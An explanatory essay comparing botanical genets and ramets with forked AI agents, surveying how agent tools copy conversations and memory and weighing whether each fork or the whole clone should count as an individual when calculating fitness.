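# Genets and ramets among forked AI agents: counting fitness per copy or per clone

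## What genets, ramets and forked agents are

In botany, a genet is everything that has grown from one fertilised egg, and a ramet is each separate plant within it. An aspen grove can hold a thousand trunks that all grew from one seed, which makes it one genet with a thousand ramets. Botanists keep both words because many plants spread by growing new plants from old ones, and anyone measuring how well such a plant is doing has to decide whether the new plants are its offspring or just more of it. Entomologists face the same question with aphids, which can bear daughters without mating.

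The same question applies to software agents. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools and using the results to choose its next step. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. Forking an agent means copying its current state, including its memory, so that two agents continue from the same past. If a company forks one agent until ten are running, all ten start with the same record of last week's work, and each then adds to its own copy. The company may then have either ten individuals or one that has grown.

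For many everyday purposes, an agent and its nine forked copies can be counted as either ten individuals or one. Calculating evolutionary fitness requires a choice, because fitness is the expected contribution to later generations and so depends on what counts as an offspring. The founding agent has nine descendants if every copy is a new individual, but none if all ten are one growing clone. A copy (one agent with its own continuing state, running or paused) is the nearest thing to a ramet, and an agent clone (all the copies descended by forking from one founding agent) is the nearest thing to a genet. That pairing is an inference from biology. Nobody appears to have published a fitness calculation for forked agents at both levels.

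### Four life cycles

The definitions of ramet and genet come from the botanist John Harper's 1977 work, and Clarke (2012) restates them in *Plant individuality*. A ramet is a physically coherent structure, such as a tree or a bush, that another ramet has produced vegetatively, meaning by ordinary growth and without a seed. A genet is the collection of all the parts that have developed from a single zygote, or fertilised egg. This shared descent makes them one genet, whether or not they are still joined. As Clarke words the definition, they need not have identical genes either, and they seldom do for long, because cells pick up mutations as they divide.

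Quaking aspen is the standard example. A growing point in a tree's root puts out a runner, which grows away from the tree, turns up towards the surface and forms a new tree there. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes groves in which hundreds or thousands of seemingly distinct trees share one root system across many acres. Such a grove is more like a single plant with many trunks than a forest. The genet is hard to kill because it survives until the last of its ramets dies.

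A strawberry plant sends out runners above ground, and each new plant puts down its own roots. The daughter arises much as an aspen trunk does, but the runner is slender and breaks easily, leaving the daughter physically separate from its parent. People can also separate plants this way by cutting them. Godfrey-Smith notes that every Red Delicious apple tree in the world is a ramet of one tree that lived in Iowa.

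Dandelions clone themselves through seeds rather than runners. They use the machinery of sexual reproduction but set seed without fertilisation, a process botanists call apomixis, so each seedling is a genetic copy of its mother. The seedling fits neither of Harper's definitions well. It is not strictly a ramet, because it did not grow vegetatively out of another plant, and it does not begin a new genet, because no fertilisation took place. It also develops from one cell, whereas aspen and strawberry ramets start from a runner of many cells. Some biologists think this one-celled start makes the seedling a new individual, and this is one of several disputes over where a clone begins.

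The same puzzle arises in animals such as aphids, which alternate between sexual and asexual reproduction. In the asexual phase, a female's unfertilised eggs develop into daughters that are genetic copies of her. These aphids feed, move and die separately, but if Harper's definition carries over from plants, all those descended asexually from one fertilised egg belong to a single genet. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 for counting all of them as one evolutionary individual.

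"Ramet" does not apply easily to dandelions and aphids, and plain "individual" assumes an answer to the question at issue. Godfrey-Smith therefore borrows the term "physiological individual" from a 1980 paper by Cook to cover any living thing that has separated from its parent or at least functions largely on its own, whatever its genes and however it arose. An aspen trunk, a strawberry plant, a dandelion and an aphid all qualify. The term is useful because it leaves open whether making a new one ever amounts to reproduction in the sense required for evolutionary theory. "Copy" can serve the same purpose for agents. It refers to anything with its own continuing state and leaves open whether making one is birth or growth.

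### The parts of an agent

The parts of an agent are harder to see than the trunk and roots of an aspen, and it matters which of the agent's parts a fork duplicates.

A model's weights are its trained numerical parameters. All agents running the same model use identical weights, even if they have no common history and belong to strangers. An agent can also use more than one set of weights. Letta's *Conversations (threads)* documents a platform where a user can run one conversation, or a single request, on a different model from the agent's usual one.

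Instructions are text people write to tell the agent how to behave. In Claude Code, a coding agent, they are kept in files named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic, its developer, distinguishes these from "auto memory", the notes Claude writes itself based on a user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every conversation, but only up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes. OpenAI's *Memories* makes a similar distinction for its coding agent, Codex. Rules that must always apply belong in AGENTS.md or other written documentation, while memories, which are off by default, serve as a local aid to recall.

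Those notes are an example of persistent memory, which is text, files or records that an agent reads and writes across sessions and that are stored separately from its weights. Letta's agents keep theirs as text files under version control, which records every edit. According to Letta's *Memory*, the model's prompt always includes the files in one folder, but the model sees only the names and descriptions of other files until they become relevant. When an agent learns something this way, it changes a file and its weights stay the same.

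The current context is the text that the model processes at a given step. It consists of the instructions, any notes the software has loaded, and the conversation so far, including tool calls and results. It doesn't last as long as persistent memory because the software condenses long conversations to make them fit. An ordinary program, which developers call the harness, queries the model and carries out its tool calls. The harness needs a host machine and usually accounts through which people can reach the agent.

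Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, separate the parts of an agent that must persist from those that can be replaced. They write the persistent agent as P = (I, M, B), where I is a record of its identity, M its private memory and unfinished work, and B its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness and host form a separate triple, E = (R, H, D), and an operator can replace any of them without ending the agent. In one operational case, they moved an installed agent from Codex to Claude, changing both the model and the harness, and its identity record, memory and task numbers stayed intact. They tested only their own system, on a few deployments, and do not claim that the agent behaved the same afterwards. Still, if they are right about what must persist, a copy that switches to another model remains part of the same line of descent,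 which is a reason to be cautious about treating weights as an agent's genes.

They also ask, "If the same memory is copied into two processes, are both the original?" They treat this as an administrative question. When someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, so the identifier can't be used to answer it. Somebody has to either authorize one copy to act as the continuation or declare a policy for running several at once. An operator would then know which copy may send the emails, but a biologist still wouldn't know how many agents there are.

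### How a fork works

A fork starts from a saved state. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* describes a toolkit that saves the user's prompt and every tool call, result and response to disk as the agent works. Someone then picks the point in this record to branch from. The default is the latest point, though several tools also accept an earlier message or checkpoint. The software copies the record up to that point and gives the copy its own identifier. It may also copy the persistent memory, or let both agents share the original. A second process then loads the copy, and the two histories diverge from its first new message.

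Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has analysed an application's login code. The developer forks the session and tells the fork to build one login scheme, OAuth2, then tells the original to continue with another, JWT. Both sessions have the analysis in their history, but neither history includes what the other session did after the fork.

The copies can diverge even when they are given the same orders. LangChain's *Use time-travel*, a guide to the agent framework LangGraph, warns that when a user replays from a checkpoint, the later steps run again and calls to the model may return different results.

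Fork commands are now common in developers' tools. *The Three Parallel-Work Primitives in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the one in the command-line version of Codex. OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, also has one, as do Moltis and the web-development library described in TanStack's *Branch From a Version*. A proposal to the Agent Client Protocol would give different agent tools a common method for forking. This method would be separate from the one for opening a new session, because a fork inherits a context that already depends on particular tools. The existing commands differ considerably in what they copy.

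| Tool | Source | What a fork copies | What a fork leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Anthropic | Conversation history, under a new ID | Original history; files on disk, which both sessions can edit |
| Codex CLI | Vaughan | Current conversation, as a new thread | Original transcript |
| OpenHands | OpenHands | Events, agent configuration, workspace metadata | Source conversation |
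| LangGraph | LangChain | A past checkpoint, with changes to its state | Original execution history |
| Moltis | Moltis | Messages up to a chosen point, choice of model | Sandbox settings, working branch of the code |
| TanStack | TanStack | One checkpoint, into an empty thread | Original thread |
| Letta | Letta | Messages in the current context | Original thread; memory, which all conversations share |

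Systems also differ in who does the forking. A fork in OpenHands sits idle until someone runs it, and the user can assign it a different agent, with other tools or another model. Moltis gives agents a tool for forking their own sessions, so an agent can start a copy while working.

Most of these commands copy a conversation but less of the agent's deeper layers, and forks often still share persistent memory. Claude Code keeps its notes per repository (a project's folder of code), so two forks working on one repository would read and write the same notes. In Letta, a forked conversation still belongs to the same agent, and when the agent edits its memory in one conversation, the change appears in all the others. Letta's *Conversations* (2026) recommends creating separate agents to isolate memory. Letta's *Shared memory* describes how an organisation can still attach one repository of common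 knowledge to several agents, while each also keeps a private memory.

Conversations that write to one memory resemble aspen trunks on one root system. Each has its own context, but what one adds to the memory reaches the rest. Two copies of an agent's whole directory on two servers are more like strawberry plants after the runner has snapped. Only the second case is a full fork by the definition given at the start, because each agent has its own memory. Developers can use the word "fork" for either case, so a command's name is poor evidence of how many copies exist.

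### What counts as a birth

Natural selection can act on a population whose members vary, pass on their traits when they reproduce, and differ in how much they reproduce. Godfrey-Smith's later chapter *Individuals* applies these conditions to anything, including genes, groups, artifacts and ideas. Forked agents seem able to meet them. Copies can accumulate different notes, a fork with its own memory starts with its source's notes, and an operator may fork one agent many times and delete another. Whether the differences are large and lasting enough to matter is an empirical question.

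Agents depend on outside software, servers and operators to copy them, and no material passes from the old agent to the new one. Neither fact rules out reproduction, since some viruses also rely on outside machinery and pass on no material. A virus multiplies only by getting a cell to copy its genetic material and build its protein coat, and *Individuals* groups viruses with genes as "scaffolded reproducers", which need a great deal of external machinery. Retroviruses such as HIV normally contribute no matter to their offspring. The infected cell makes each new particle, and only the sequence carries over. Since retroviruses evolve, Godfrey-Smith concludes that Darwinian reproduction does not require a material contribution from the parent.

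Restarting an agent, reopening its session or moving it to another server does not increase the number of agents, whether one counts copies or clones. *Individuals* treats metamorphosis the same way, because a caterpillar yields at most one butterfly and so is replaced without multiplying.

Forking does multiply something, and here the count depends on a decision. As Clarke points out, a demographer has to settle what to count before the counting begins. With pigs the decision is so obvious that nobody notices making it. With plants it is not, and Harper's own bookkeeping shows how much hangs on it. The demographer marks off an area of forest, returns at intervals and records the births and deaths of trees. The size of a genet then follows from

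g(t+1) = g(t) + B − D

where g is the number of modules (trunks, shoots or any other repeated part), B is the number of module births and D the number of module deaths. There are births in the formula, yet Harper read the result as growth. Demographers who follow him use the size of a genet as a stand-in for its fitness, on the reasoning that a genet with more trunks will set more seed. Botanists who prefer to count ramets take the same B as reproduction in its own right, and score a ramet by its seeds and its daughter ramets together.

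The two readings can give different answers about which plant is doing better. Suppose two aspen genets, a north grove and a south grove, start with 100 trunks each. Over ten years the north grove grows 60 new trunks and loses 20, ending with 140, but none of its seeds takes root. The south grove grows 10 trunks and loses 20, ending with 90, but three of its seeds grow into new trees. If every new trunk and seedling counts as a birth, the north grove does better, with 60 births to 13. (Botanists usually give seeds less weight because a seed gets only half its genes from each parent, which would widen the gap.) If only new genets count, the south grove does better, with three births to none. Harper's measure of size would also favour the north grove, but it would be misleading here because the extra trunks have produced no extra seedlings.

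Even an accurate log of nine forks and two deletions in a month isn't enough to calculate fitness until we decide whether a fork is a birth or growth. If it is a birth, the founding agent's line has had nine births. If it is growth, the line has a bigger clone but no offspring, and a birth would have to be some other event, perhaps the start of a new agent with an empty memory.

The choice between copies and clones as units also determines where to look for variation. If copies are the units, selection could act on any heritable difference between two copies, including one that arose an hour after the fork. Selection among clones could act only on differences between clones, so when a copy writes itself a useful note, that counts as a change in one part of a single individual.

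## The argument for counting the whole clone as one individual

Biologists who count only clones treat the production of new ramets as growth, however far apart the ramets end up. Janzen took this view furthest in his 1977 paper, and others have since supplied steps he left out of the argument. Godfrey-Smith presents the argument as a series of comparisons that begins with an ordinary oak and ends with dandelions. Each comparison changes one feature of the plant, and the reader has to decide whether that feature should alter the count.

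### From an oak to a dandelion

Each branch of an oak grows from its own tip and produces its own pollen and acorns, yet we count the oak as one tree. An aspen grove also branches, but it does so underground, so its trunks look separate. A difference in shape, or in how visible the connection is, seems a poor reason to count differently. If the oak is one individual, so is the grove. This applies even to Pando, an aspen clone that covers 43 hectares and has an estimated 47,000 ramets (Rogers and McAvoy, *Mule deer impede Pando's recovery*).

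The violet spreads by runners, as a strawberry does. Its runners are thinner than aspen roots and break easily, but they produce new ramets in the same way. The philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin concluded in 2004 that anyone who counts a tree as an individual must also count all of a violet's ramets together as one individual. Otherwise, someone could create a new individual by stepping on a runner and breaking it.

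A dandelion's clonal offspring grow from seeds, so no runner ever joins them to the parent. Janzen argued that the whole clone is still one "evolutionary individual". At any moment some of its parts are drifting as seeds, while others are growing, flowering or dying. He wrote that natural selection could have produced a plant with all these parts in contact, but that scattering them suits the resource dandelions live on. He described the clone as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

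Janzen applied the same reasoning to aphids. He saw the daughters that a female bears without mating as parts of one insect spread across many places. If the aphids covering a rose bush in early summer all descend asexually from one fertilised egg, then on his view their rapid increase is growth rather than a population explosion, much like a groundhog putting on fat before winter.

Robert Cook added in a 1980 article on clonal plants that a clone, like a person, has a birth and a death. In a passage Clarke quotes, he wrote that the clone had "a unique time of conception" and will die when its last stem does. This makes it possible to date a clone's life and, in principle, to count the new clones it leaves behind.

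As Godfrey-Smith points out, those who count the clone as one individual mean that new ramets are further parts of one particular thing, as pages are parts of one book. This is a stronger claim than saying that the ramets are alike. Two copies of a novel have the same text but are still two books, and if ramets were alike only in that way, a botanist could count each as a separate offspring.

The comparison between the oak and the aspen is persuasive, but it supports only the conclusion that the two should be counted the same way. Someone who is sure that a violet's ramets are many individuals can reason back up the series and conclude that each branch of an oak is an individual too. This was once a respectable opinion. Clarke quotes Richard Bradley, who wrote in 1721 that the twigs and branches of trees "are really so many plants", and she describes similar views among nineteenth-century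 botanists. The argument therefore needs a separate reason for counting the oak as one individual in the first place.

Janzen's extension of the argument to dandelions has another weakness. He inferred from the advantages of scattering that the scattered plants are one well-arranged organism, but scattered offspring would have the same advantages. Parents of many species do well to send their young to different places, and nobody concludes that the family is a single animal. Calling the arrangement the best one *for the clone* already assumes that the clone is what benefits.

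### Bacteria and genetic novelty

A general rule might supply what the comparisons lack. Godfrey-Smith considers the most likely candidate, that reproduction requires a new individual and a new individual must differ genetically from its parents. This would explain why an acorn can start a new individual and a runner can't. It also fits sexual reproduction, the kind people know best. A child can't be a mere continuation of both parents, so there is little doubt that it is a new individual.

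Bacteria are a problem for the rule because they multiply by dividing in two. Unless a mutation occurs, both cells have the genes of the cell that divided, so under the rule nothing has reproduced. Viruses would reproduce only when they mutated or recombined. Human identical twins would be one person growing in two places, which is odd. Godfrey-Smith's objection, however, is that bacteria and viruses plainly evolve, so whatever they do when they multiply must be enough for natural selection.

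Suppose a dish holds 1,000 bacteria and one of them has a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. The antibiotic kills the other 999, and the survivor's line then doubles ten times without further mutation. There are now 1,024 resistant cells, and resistance has gone from one cell in a thousand to all of them. Under the novelty rule, there have been no births since the mutation, so a biologist using it would record 999 deaths but could not describe the multiplication that refilled the dish.

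Those who count the whole clone as one individual can use Harper's definition by descent from one fertilised egg, so that small mutations inside a clone no longer matter. But that definition isn't general, because bacteria have no fertilised eggs. It either doesn't apply to them or makes all living bacteria part of one individual. Botanists may still find it a sensible convention for plants that reproduce sexually, but they can't claim that it follows from the theory of natural selection, so they would need a separate argument to extend it to other things that get copied.

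Godfrey-Smith's explanation for the rule's appeal seems right. When one cell divides, there are visibly two cells, so nobody needs a genetic test to tell growth from reproduction. The distinction is harder to make in multicellular bodies, because new material may be either more of the same body or the start of another. Genetic novelty then looks like a convenient way to decide.

### Clones that never have sex

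Even for plants, the clone view runs into difficulty when sex stops altogether. Harper's followers can use a clone's size as a stand-in for its fitness only while its ramets set seed. If a clone has n ramets and each sets s seeds on average, the clone sets

n × s

seeds. If s is zero, the product is zero for any n, and size no longer stands in for anything.

Clarke uses the example of Hydrilla, a waterweed. All the Hydrilla in Florida is female and can't make seeds. It spreads by tubers and by buds that drop off the plant, and it has choked waterways throughout the state. If only sexually produced clones count as offspring, its fitness is zero, lower than that of a feeble pond plant that left a single seedling before dying.

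The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Plants Without Partners* describes a case similar to Hydrilla, the orange daylily, whose flowers are sterile. Thousands of patches grow across Missouri, and most of them probably came from one plant, which by the same rule has never reproduced.

Some clones appear to have zero fitness only because the study was short. *Establishment, persistence, and growth of aspen (Populus tremuloides) seedlings*, a review of aspen in Yellowstone National Park, reports that aspen very rarely establishes from seed in the Rocky Mountains, where most living clones probably began hundreds or thousands of years ago. Yet new clones have appeared occasionally throughout the Holocene, roughly the last 11,700 years. A demographer who watched one grove for a decade would probably record no seedlings, but the grove might still have a reasonable chance of producing some over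 the next thousand years. Fitness is an expected value, so it includes that chance. Mock and colleagues (2008) write that, in the long term, the balance between sexual and asexual reproduction determines how far clonal plants dominate and persist across a landscape. Hydrilla in Florida has no comparable chance of producing seedlings unless male plants arrive.

Some defenders accept the zero and argue that it fairly reflects a clone's long-term prospects. Sex recombines genes, which gives a species new combinations of traits. A clone without sex can thrive while conditions suit it, but when the climate shifts or a new disease arrives, it may adapt too slowly, and its sexual competitors will replace it. On this account, Hydrilla is an evolutionary dead end even though it survives today.

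The evidence doesn't settle whether that forecast is right. According to Clarke, both camps can cite studies comparing extinction rates in sexual and asexual groups. Defenders of the clone view also predict that harmful mutations will build up in plants without sex, but researchers have not found especially high levels of them. Clonal plants may repair their DNA well, or selection among their parts may remove the mutations. Ally and colleagues did find that long-lived clones become worse at sexual reproduction. But Clarke notes that unless vegetative growth is excluded from fitness, which is the point in dispute, this doesn't show that cloning is harmful.

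The phrase "the long run" also poses a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a measure by Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey that takes the long run literally. They consider every line of descent an organism might leave, weight each by its probability, and calculate the average rate at which the lines grow as the number of generations increases without limit. If every possible line eventually dies out, fitness is zero. Hydrilla may well score zero on this measure, but so would any sexual plant whose descendants are all certain to go extinct. A defender who wants Hydrilla to score zero and oaks to score more has to pick a date by which to judge them.

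Even if the forecast is correct, a fitness of zero doesn't reflect how the clone is doing now. Hydrilla fills the waterways of a state, yet it gets the same score as a sexless clone that died in its first winter. A measure with this result is of little use to anyone studying why hydrilla has spread.

### Fitness as size or persistence

Someone who counts the whole clone as one individual can avoid assigning it zero fitness by changing what fitness measures. One biologically motivated proposal bases fitness on how much a living system expands, and another bases it on how long the system lasts.

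The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed expansion as a measure of evolutionary success. He wanted a theory that covered whole communities of species, which don't have offspring in the ordinary sense, so he measured success by the amount of energy a community controls. For a species with regular generations, more offspring usually means more energy, so ordinary fitness counts still work as an approximation. Under this proposal, a Hydrilla clone would score highly because it covers so much water and catches so much light. But the proposal doesn't easily explain why a system might evolve to use energy more efficiently without controlling more of it.

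In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard drew on clonal plants, colonial animals and ecosystems to argue that fitness can be assessed by how well lineages persist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the definition, lineage X is fitter than lineage Y if X has the higher propensity to persist for some stated length of time. Having many offspring and growing into an enormous grove are then both good ways to persist.

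Aspen was one of Bouchard's main examples. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, quotes his later description of how a grove spreads. The shared roots carry nutrients to the newest trunks, so the grove can occupy ground faster than its competitors and hold it for thousands of years. Bouchard regarded the grove as one tree that looks like a forest. He also allowed for selection within the clone, because its trunks differ in how well they do and those differences can change the make-up of the whole.

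Papale's objection to Bouchard is that a population whose members persist without reproducing must shrink. Suppose that 50 of 100 clones have deep roots and a 90% chance of surviving each century, while the other 50 have shallow roots and a 50% chance. After three centuries we should expect about 36 deep-rooted clones and six shallow-rooted ones. Deep-rooted clones have gone from 50% of the population to about 85%, so something like selection has occurred. But fewer than half the clones are left, and if none ever founds a new clone, all of them will eventually die.

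This matters because selection is supposed to explain how complicated traits arise as well as which existing traits become common. Complicated traits usually build up in steps. When a useful change spreads to many individuals, the next useful change has more chances to occur. In a dwindling population, a useful change becomes more common only because its rivals disappear, and the next one has fewer and fewer chances to occur. Differences in persistence can therefore explain why deep roots are common among old clones, but they do much less to explain how roots became so elaborate.

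Papale argues that selection needs variation related to fitness and some form of inheritance across the population, but not parents and offspring. He argues that it can also build adaptations if the population is regenerated. New members have to come from somewhere, but no particular old member has to be their parent. This helps considerably to defend the idea of persistence, although it shifts attention from the single clone to whatever supplies new ones.

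### Forking as growth

The same series of comparisons can be extended to agents by inference from the botany. The first case is an agent that holds several conversations and keeps one memory for all of them, as Letta's agents do. Most people would call this one agent, as they call an oak one tree. In the second case, a Claude Code session is forked and both branches share the same notes, like aspen trunks on common roots. In the third, each branch has its own copy of the notes. The copying works in much the same way as in the second case, but the branches no longer share a store. If breaking a violet's runner doesn't create a new individual, then keeping the notes in separate folders shouldn't create a new agent.

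Janzen's extension of his argument to dandelions also has a counterpart among forked agents. An operator with one large job can have a single agent work through the parts in turn, or fork the agent and give each of ten copies a part. Forking may suit the job better. Cook similarly suggested that plants might spread out to exploit resources that occur in patches, and Clarke cites evidence that some plants direct their new growth towards better ground. On this reading, ten forks working on ten parts of a codebase are one agent that has spread out to reach its work, as a plant spreads out to reach resources.

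The objections also apply to AI agents. Somebody who regards separate agents as separate individuals can reverse the comparisons and conclude that a Letta agent with five conversations was already five agents. The novelty rule works no better for software than for bacteria. A fork begins with the same memory as its source, so forking would never count as a birth. The copy would instead count as born when it wrote its first note of its own, even though nobody was copying anything at that moment.

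Agents differ from aspen most in that they don't reproduce sexually. A botanist can use a grove's size to predict how many seeds it will produce, but agent clones produce no seeds, and forking doesn't lead to two clones combining to found a third. An operator may start a fresh agent with an empty memory, but the existing clone needn't have had any part in that. If only new clones count as offspring, most agent clones would score zero, like Hydrilla, however many copies they had. Anyone who wants useful numbers from counting agent clones therefore has to treat size or duration as fitness itself, and can't justify this by saying that it predicts seed production.

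Papale's point about shrinking populations is less troubling for AI agents than for plants, because operators keep founding new agents and so could supply the regeneration his account requires. Unrelated new agents would be enough to maintain the population, but adaptations would accumulate only if new agents inherited something from the clones that had lasted, perhaps because operators copied the instructions of agents that had worked well.

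Ranking clones by size can also give a different order from ranking them by duration. One clone might have 1,000 copies running under a single account, and another ten copies running under ten unconnected accounts. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of being deleted within a year, independently of the others, and the provider has a 5% chance of closing the large clone's account in that time, which would destroy the whole clone. After a year, the large clone would have 475 copies left on average and the small one five. But the large clone would have about a 5% chance of having disappeared, against about 0.1% for the small one. An operator who wants a lot of work done would prefer the large clone, while one who wants the agent's memories to survive would prefer the small one.

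### Spreading the risk

The small clone's safety comes from an advantage that Cook claimed for clonal plants in 1979, which is that one accident is less likely to destroy every part if the parts are spread out. For agents the calculation is short. If an operator deletes each copy with probability q, and each deletion is independent of the others, a clone of n copies dies with probability

qⁿ

With q = 0.5, a single copy has an even chance of being deleted, while the chance that ten copies are all deleted is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Having ten copies makes it much more likely that at least one copy survives, though each still faces a 50% chance of deletion.

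The formula depends heavily on independence. Copies of a hosted model all need its weights, and if the developer stops offering that model, every copy that can't run without it stops as well. Let w be the probability of this happening. The clone then dies if the weights are withdrawn, or if they are not withdrawn but every copy is deleted anyway:

w + (1 − w)qⁿ

Suppose w is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

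| Copies | Chance the clone dies from separate deletions | Chance with a 1% risk of withdrawal added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

The first few copies help almost as much as before. After about ten, further copies hardly matter, because the risk can't fall below 1%. The risk of withdrawal makes a bigger difference over time. If the operator restores the clone to ten copies every year from the survivors, and the yearly risks stay the same, the clone's chance of dying within ten years is about 1% without the risk of withdrawal and about 10% with it.

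The ramets of an aspen clone also face shared causes of death. Rogers and McAvoy list drought and chronic browsing among the pressures on aspen, and they report that mule deer are impeding Pando's recovery. Having 47,000 ramets protects Pando very well against a falling branch, but much less against a drought that dries out all 43 hectares or deer that can reach the whole grove.

Agents may have a way to survive that trees lack. Zhao and Zhao moved an agent from one company's model to another's with its memory intact, so the loss of a model need not end the clone. If there were a 90% chance that at least one copy could make such a move, the risk from withdrawal would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and a clone of ten would have about a 0.2% chance of dying. This assumes that the agent on the new model still belongs to the old clone. Someone who thinks the weights are essential to an agent's identity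 would say that the clone died and its memory passed to a successor.

Having a single operator may be a more serious shared risk than withdrawal. The same person often runs all ten copies for the same project and may delete them all together when the project ends. The deletions then aren't independent, and 0.5¹⁰ greatly underestimates the chance of losing every copy. Copies run by different operators on different machines would come closer to the formula's assumption of independence.

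Having many parts spreads a clone's risk, which is in the clone's interest if clones can have interests, but this doesn't show that the parts make up one individual. A bird with ten chicks, each with an independent and even chance of dying before it breeds, also has about a one in a thousand chance of losing them all, and biologists count those chicks as offspring. To show that forking is a clone's way of surviving, researchers would need to find clones that differ in how readily they spread their copies, and show that those that spread more last longer and pass on the tendency. So far, an operator usually makes the decision, and may have forked the agent ten times only because there were ten tasks to do.

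## The argument for counting each copy as a new individual

Biologists who count ramets treat each new one as a birth. On this view, every Hydrilla plant that grows from a tuber or a dropped bud counts as a descendant, whereas Hydrilla has zero fitness if only sexually produced clones count as offspring. Counting ramets also lets botanists count separate bodies, as zoologists do. Godfrey-Smith points out in *Philosophy of Biology* (2014) that the people who worked out the mathematics of evolution mostly had in mind organisms that are easy to count, such as humans and fruit flies.

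### Two kinds of offspring

Biologists usually measure a generation from one fertilised egg to the next. In 1992 the ecologist Torbjörn Fagerström proposed that botanists measure it from one growing point to the next. A growing point, or meristem, is a patch of tissue whose cells keep dividing and can still produce every part of the plant. On this view, a ramet has two kinds of offspring, seeds and new ramets, and Clarke gives its fitness as the sum of the two.

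Fagerström's reason is that a piece of plant matters for what it can go on to produce. Its size and origin are irrelevant as long as it is totipotent, meaning that it can develop into a complete plant. A runner is totipotent, while a shed petal is not.

Botanists usually weight the two kinds of offspring by relatedness, because a new ramet inherits all its parent's genes and a seed from a cross inherits half. The fitness of a ramet is then

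w = R + ½S

where R is the number of daughter ramets that establish themselves and S the number of seedlings that do. Suppose one strawberry plant leaves four daughter ramets and two seedlings, while another leaves one daughter ramet and six seedlings. A plain count favours the second plant by seven to six, but the weighted sum favours the first by five to four. (A full count would also include the seeds each plant fathers through its pollen.) The half applies only to seeds from a cross. A dandelion's clonal seed carries all its mother's genes, so it would get the same weight as a ramet.

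The biologists Pan and Price also count clonal offspring, and Clarke notes that they want a measure of fitness that combines this count with genetic information. The genetic information matters because selection can act among genotypes through ramet production alone. Suppose a field starts with 50 ramets of each of two strawberry genotypes, and no seeds take root. Each year, every ramet of the fast genotype leaves three ramets, counting itself if it survives, and every ramet of the slow genotype leaves two. After three years the field has 1,350 fast ramets and 400 slow ones, so the fast genotype's share has risen from 50% to 77%. A botanist who counted only clones would record two individuals that had grown, and no births. But the mix of genes in the field has changed, and if seeds take root later, more of them will carry the fast genotype's genes.

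Agents have no counterpart to crossing, so the sum would reduce to the number of forks if every fork counted equally. But forks can differ in how much they inherit. A LangGraph user can branch from an earlier checkpoint, and a fork taken from last month's checkpoint inherits nothing that its source has learned since. Biologists can measure relatedness by the share of genes passed on, but there is no agreed unit for the share of a memory.

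### How small a unit to count

Some of those who reject the clone as the unit choose a unit smaller than the ramet. The biologists Tuomi and Vuorisalo argued in 1989 that modules are the only parts of a plant that truly reproduce. A typical module is a shoot or root tip with its own growing point. It grows and ages on its own schedule, and with enough nutrients it can survive and set seed apart from the rest of the plant. They held that larger units matter because modules interact within them, and that the interacting group needn't be a whole genet. On their view, an oak is a population of shoots, much as Richard Bradley thought in 1721.

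A defender of ramets therefore needs a reason to stop at the ramet. Clarke lists a few that botanists have given. A ramet has specialised parts and passes recognisably from young to mature to old, whereas it means little to call a genet young or mature. Aarssen (2014), in *Estimating fitness from offspring counts in clonal seed plants*, offers a more exact rule. He counts "rooted units", each with its own roots and shoots joined through a local zone of vascular tissue, which carries water and sugars. A rooted unit counts as one offspring whether it came from a seed or from clonal growth.

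Aarssen answers the usual objections by comparing ramets with plants grown from seed. New ramets are normally genetically identical, but so are seedlings from clonal seeds or from highly inbred sexual lines. A young ramet draws food from its parent through the runner, but an embryo also draws on food its mother stored in the seed. He does not think lifelong help between connected plants is an obstacle either, because unconnected neighbours also help each other. These comparisons are effective against anyone who counts such seedlings as new individuals, but not against Janzen, who thought clonally produced dandelions were all one individual.

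It is similarly unclear how finely to divide a software agent. A Letta agent with five conversations has five separate contexts, and a user can fork any of them. Each conversation is therefore a little like a module, but all five depend on one memory. A rule similar to Aarssen's would count something as a separate agent only if it has both its own continuing state and its own persistent memory. Under that rule, the five conversations would be one agent, and two copies with separate memories would be two.

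### What natural selection requires

Godfrey-Smith thinks evolutionary theory requires much less than reproduction in the ordinary sense, in which existing individuals bring about new individuals of the same kind. If a strawberry's ramets vary, differ in how many further ramets they produce, and pass on their distinctive traits, the population can evolve by natural selection. He answers the objection that making ramets is only similar to reproduction by saying that "reproduction-like processes are enough".

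In *A general model for selection among modules in haplo-diploid life histories*, Poore and Fagerström point out that modular organisms such as plants form their reproductive cells late, so a genetic change that arises during growth can reach both sexual and asexual offspring. They conclude that evolutionary theory shouldn't confine selection to individuals that began as fertilised eggs.

Exact duplicates can also be parent and offspring. Godfrey-Smith treats reproduction as a relation between particular things, and two particular things can be of exactly the same type, like two copies of a novel. A biologist needs to know which came from which, and roughly where one ends and the other begins. Reproduction therefore doesn't require genetic novelty, a requirement that was already hard to defend given how bacteria reproduce. The clone view could still be right, because Janzen claimed that the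 ramets are parts of one thing, and parts can also be exactly alike. The case for counting ramets depends on their capacity to vary and multiply at different rates. Clones can have that capacity too, so Godfrey-Smith's account allows a biologist to count either.

Transmissible cancers are a harder case for those who count only clones. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another. Each line began with an animal's own cells and has since accumulated mutations and undergone selection over many generations. If a genet is everything that developed from one fertilised egg, the dog tumour is still part of the first dog that had it, even when it grows in other dogs. That count would be useless to a biologist studying how the tumour evolves.

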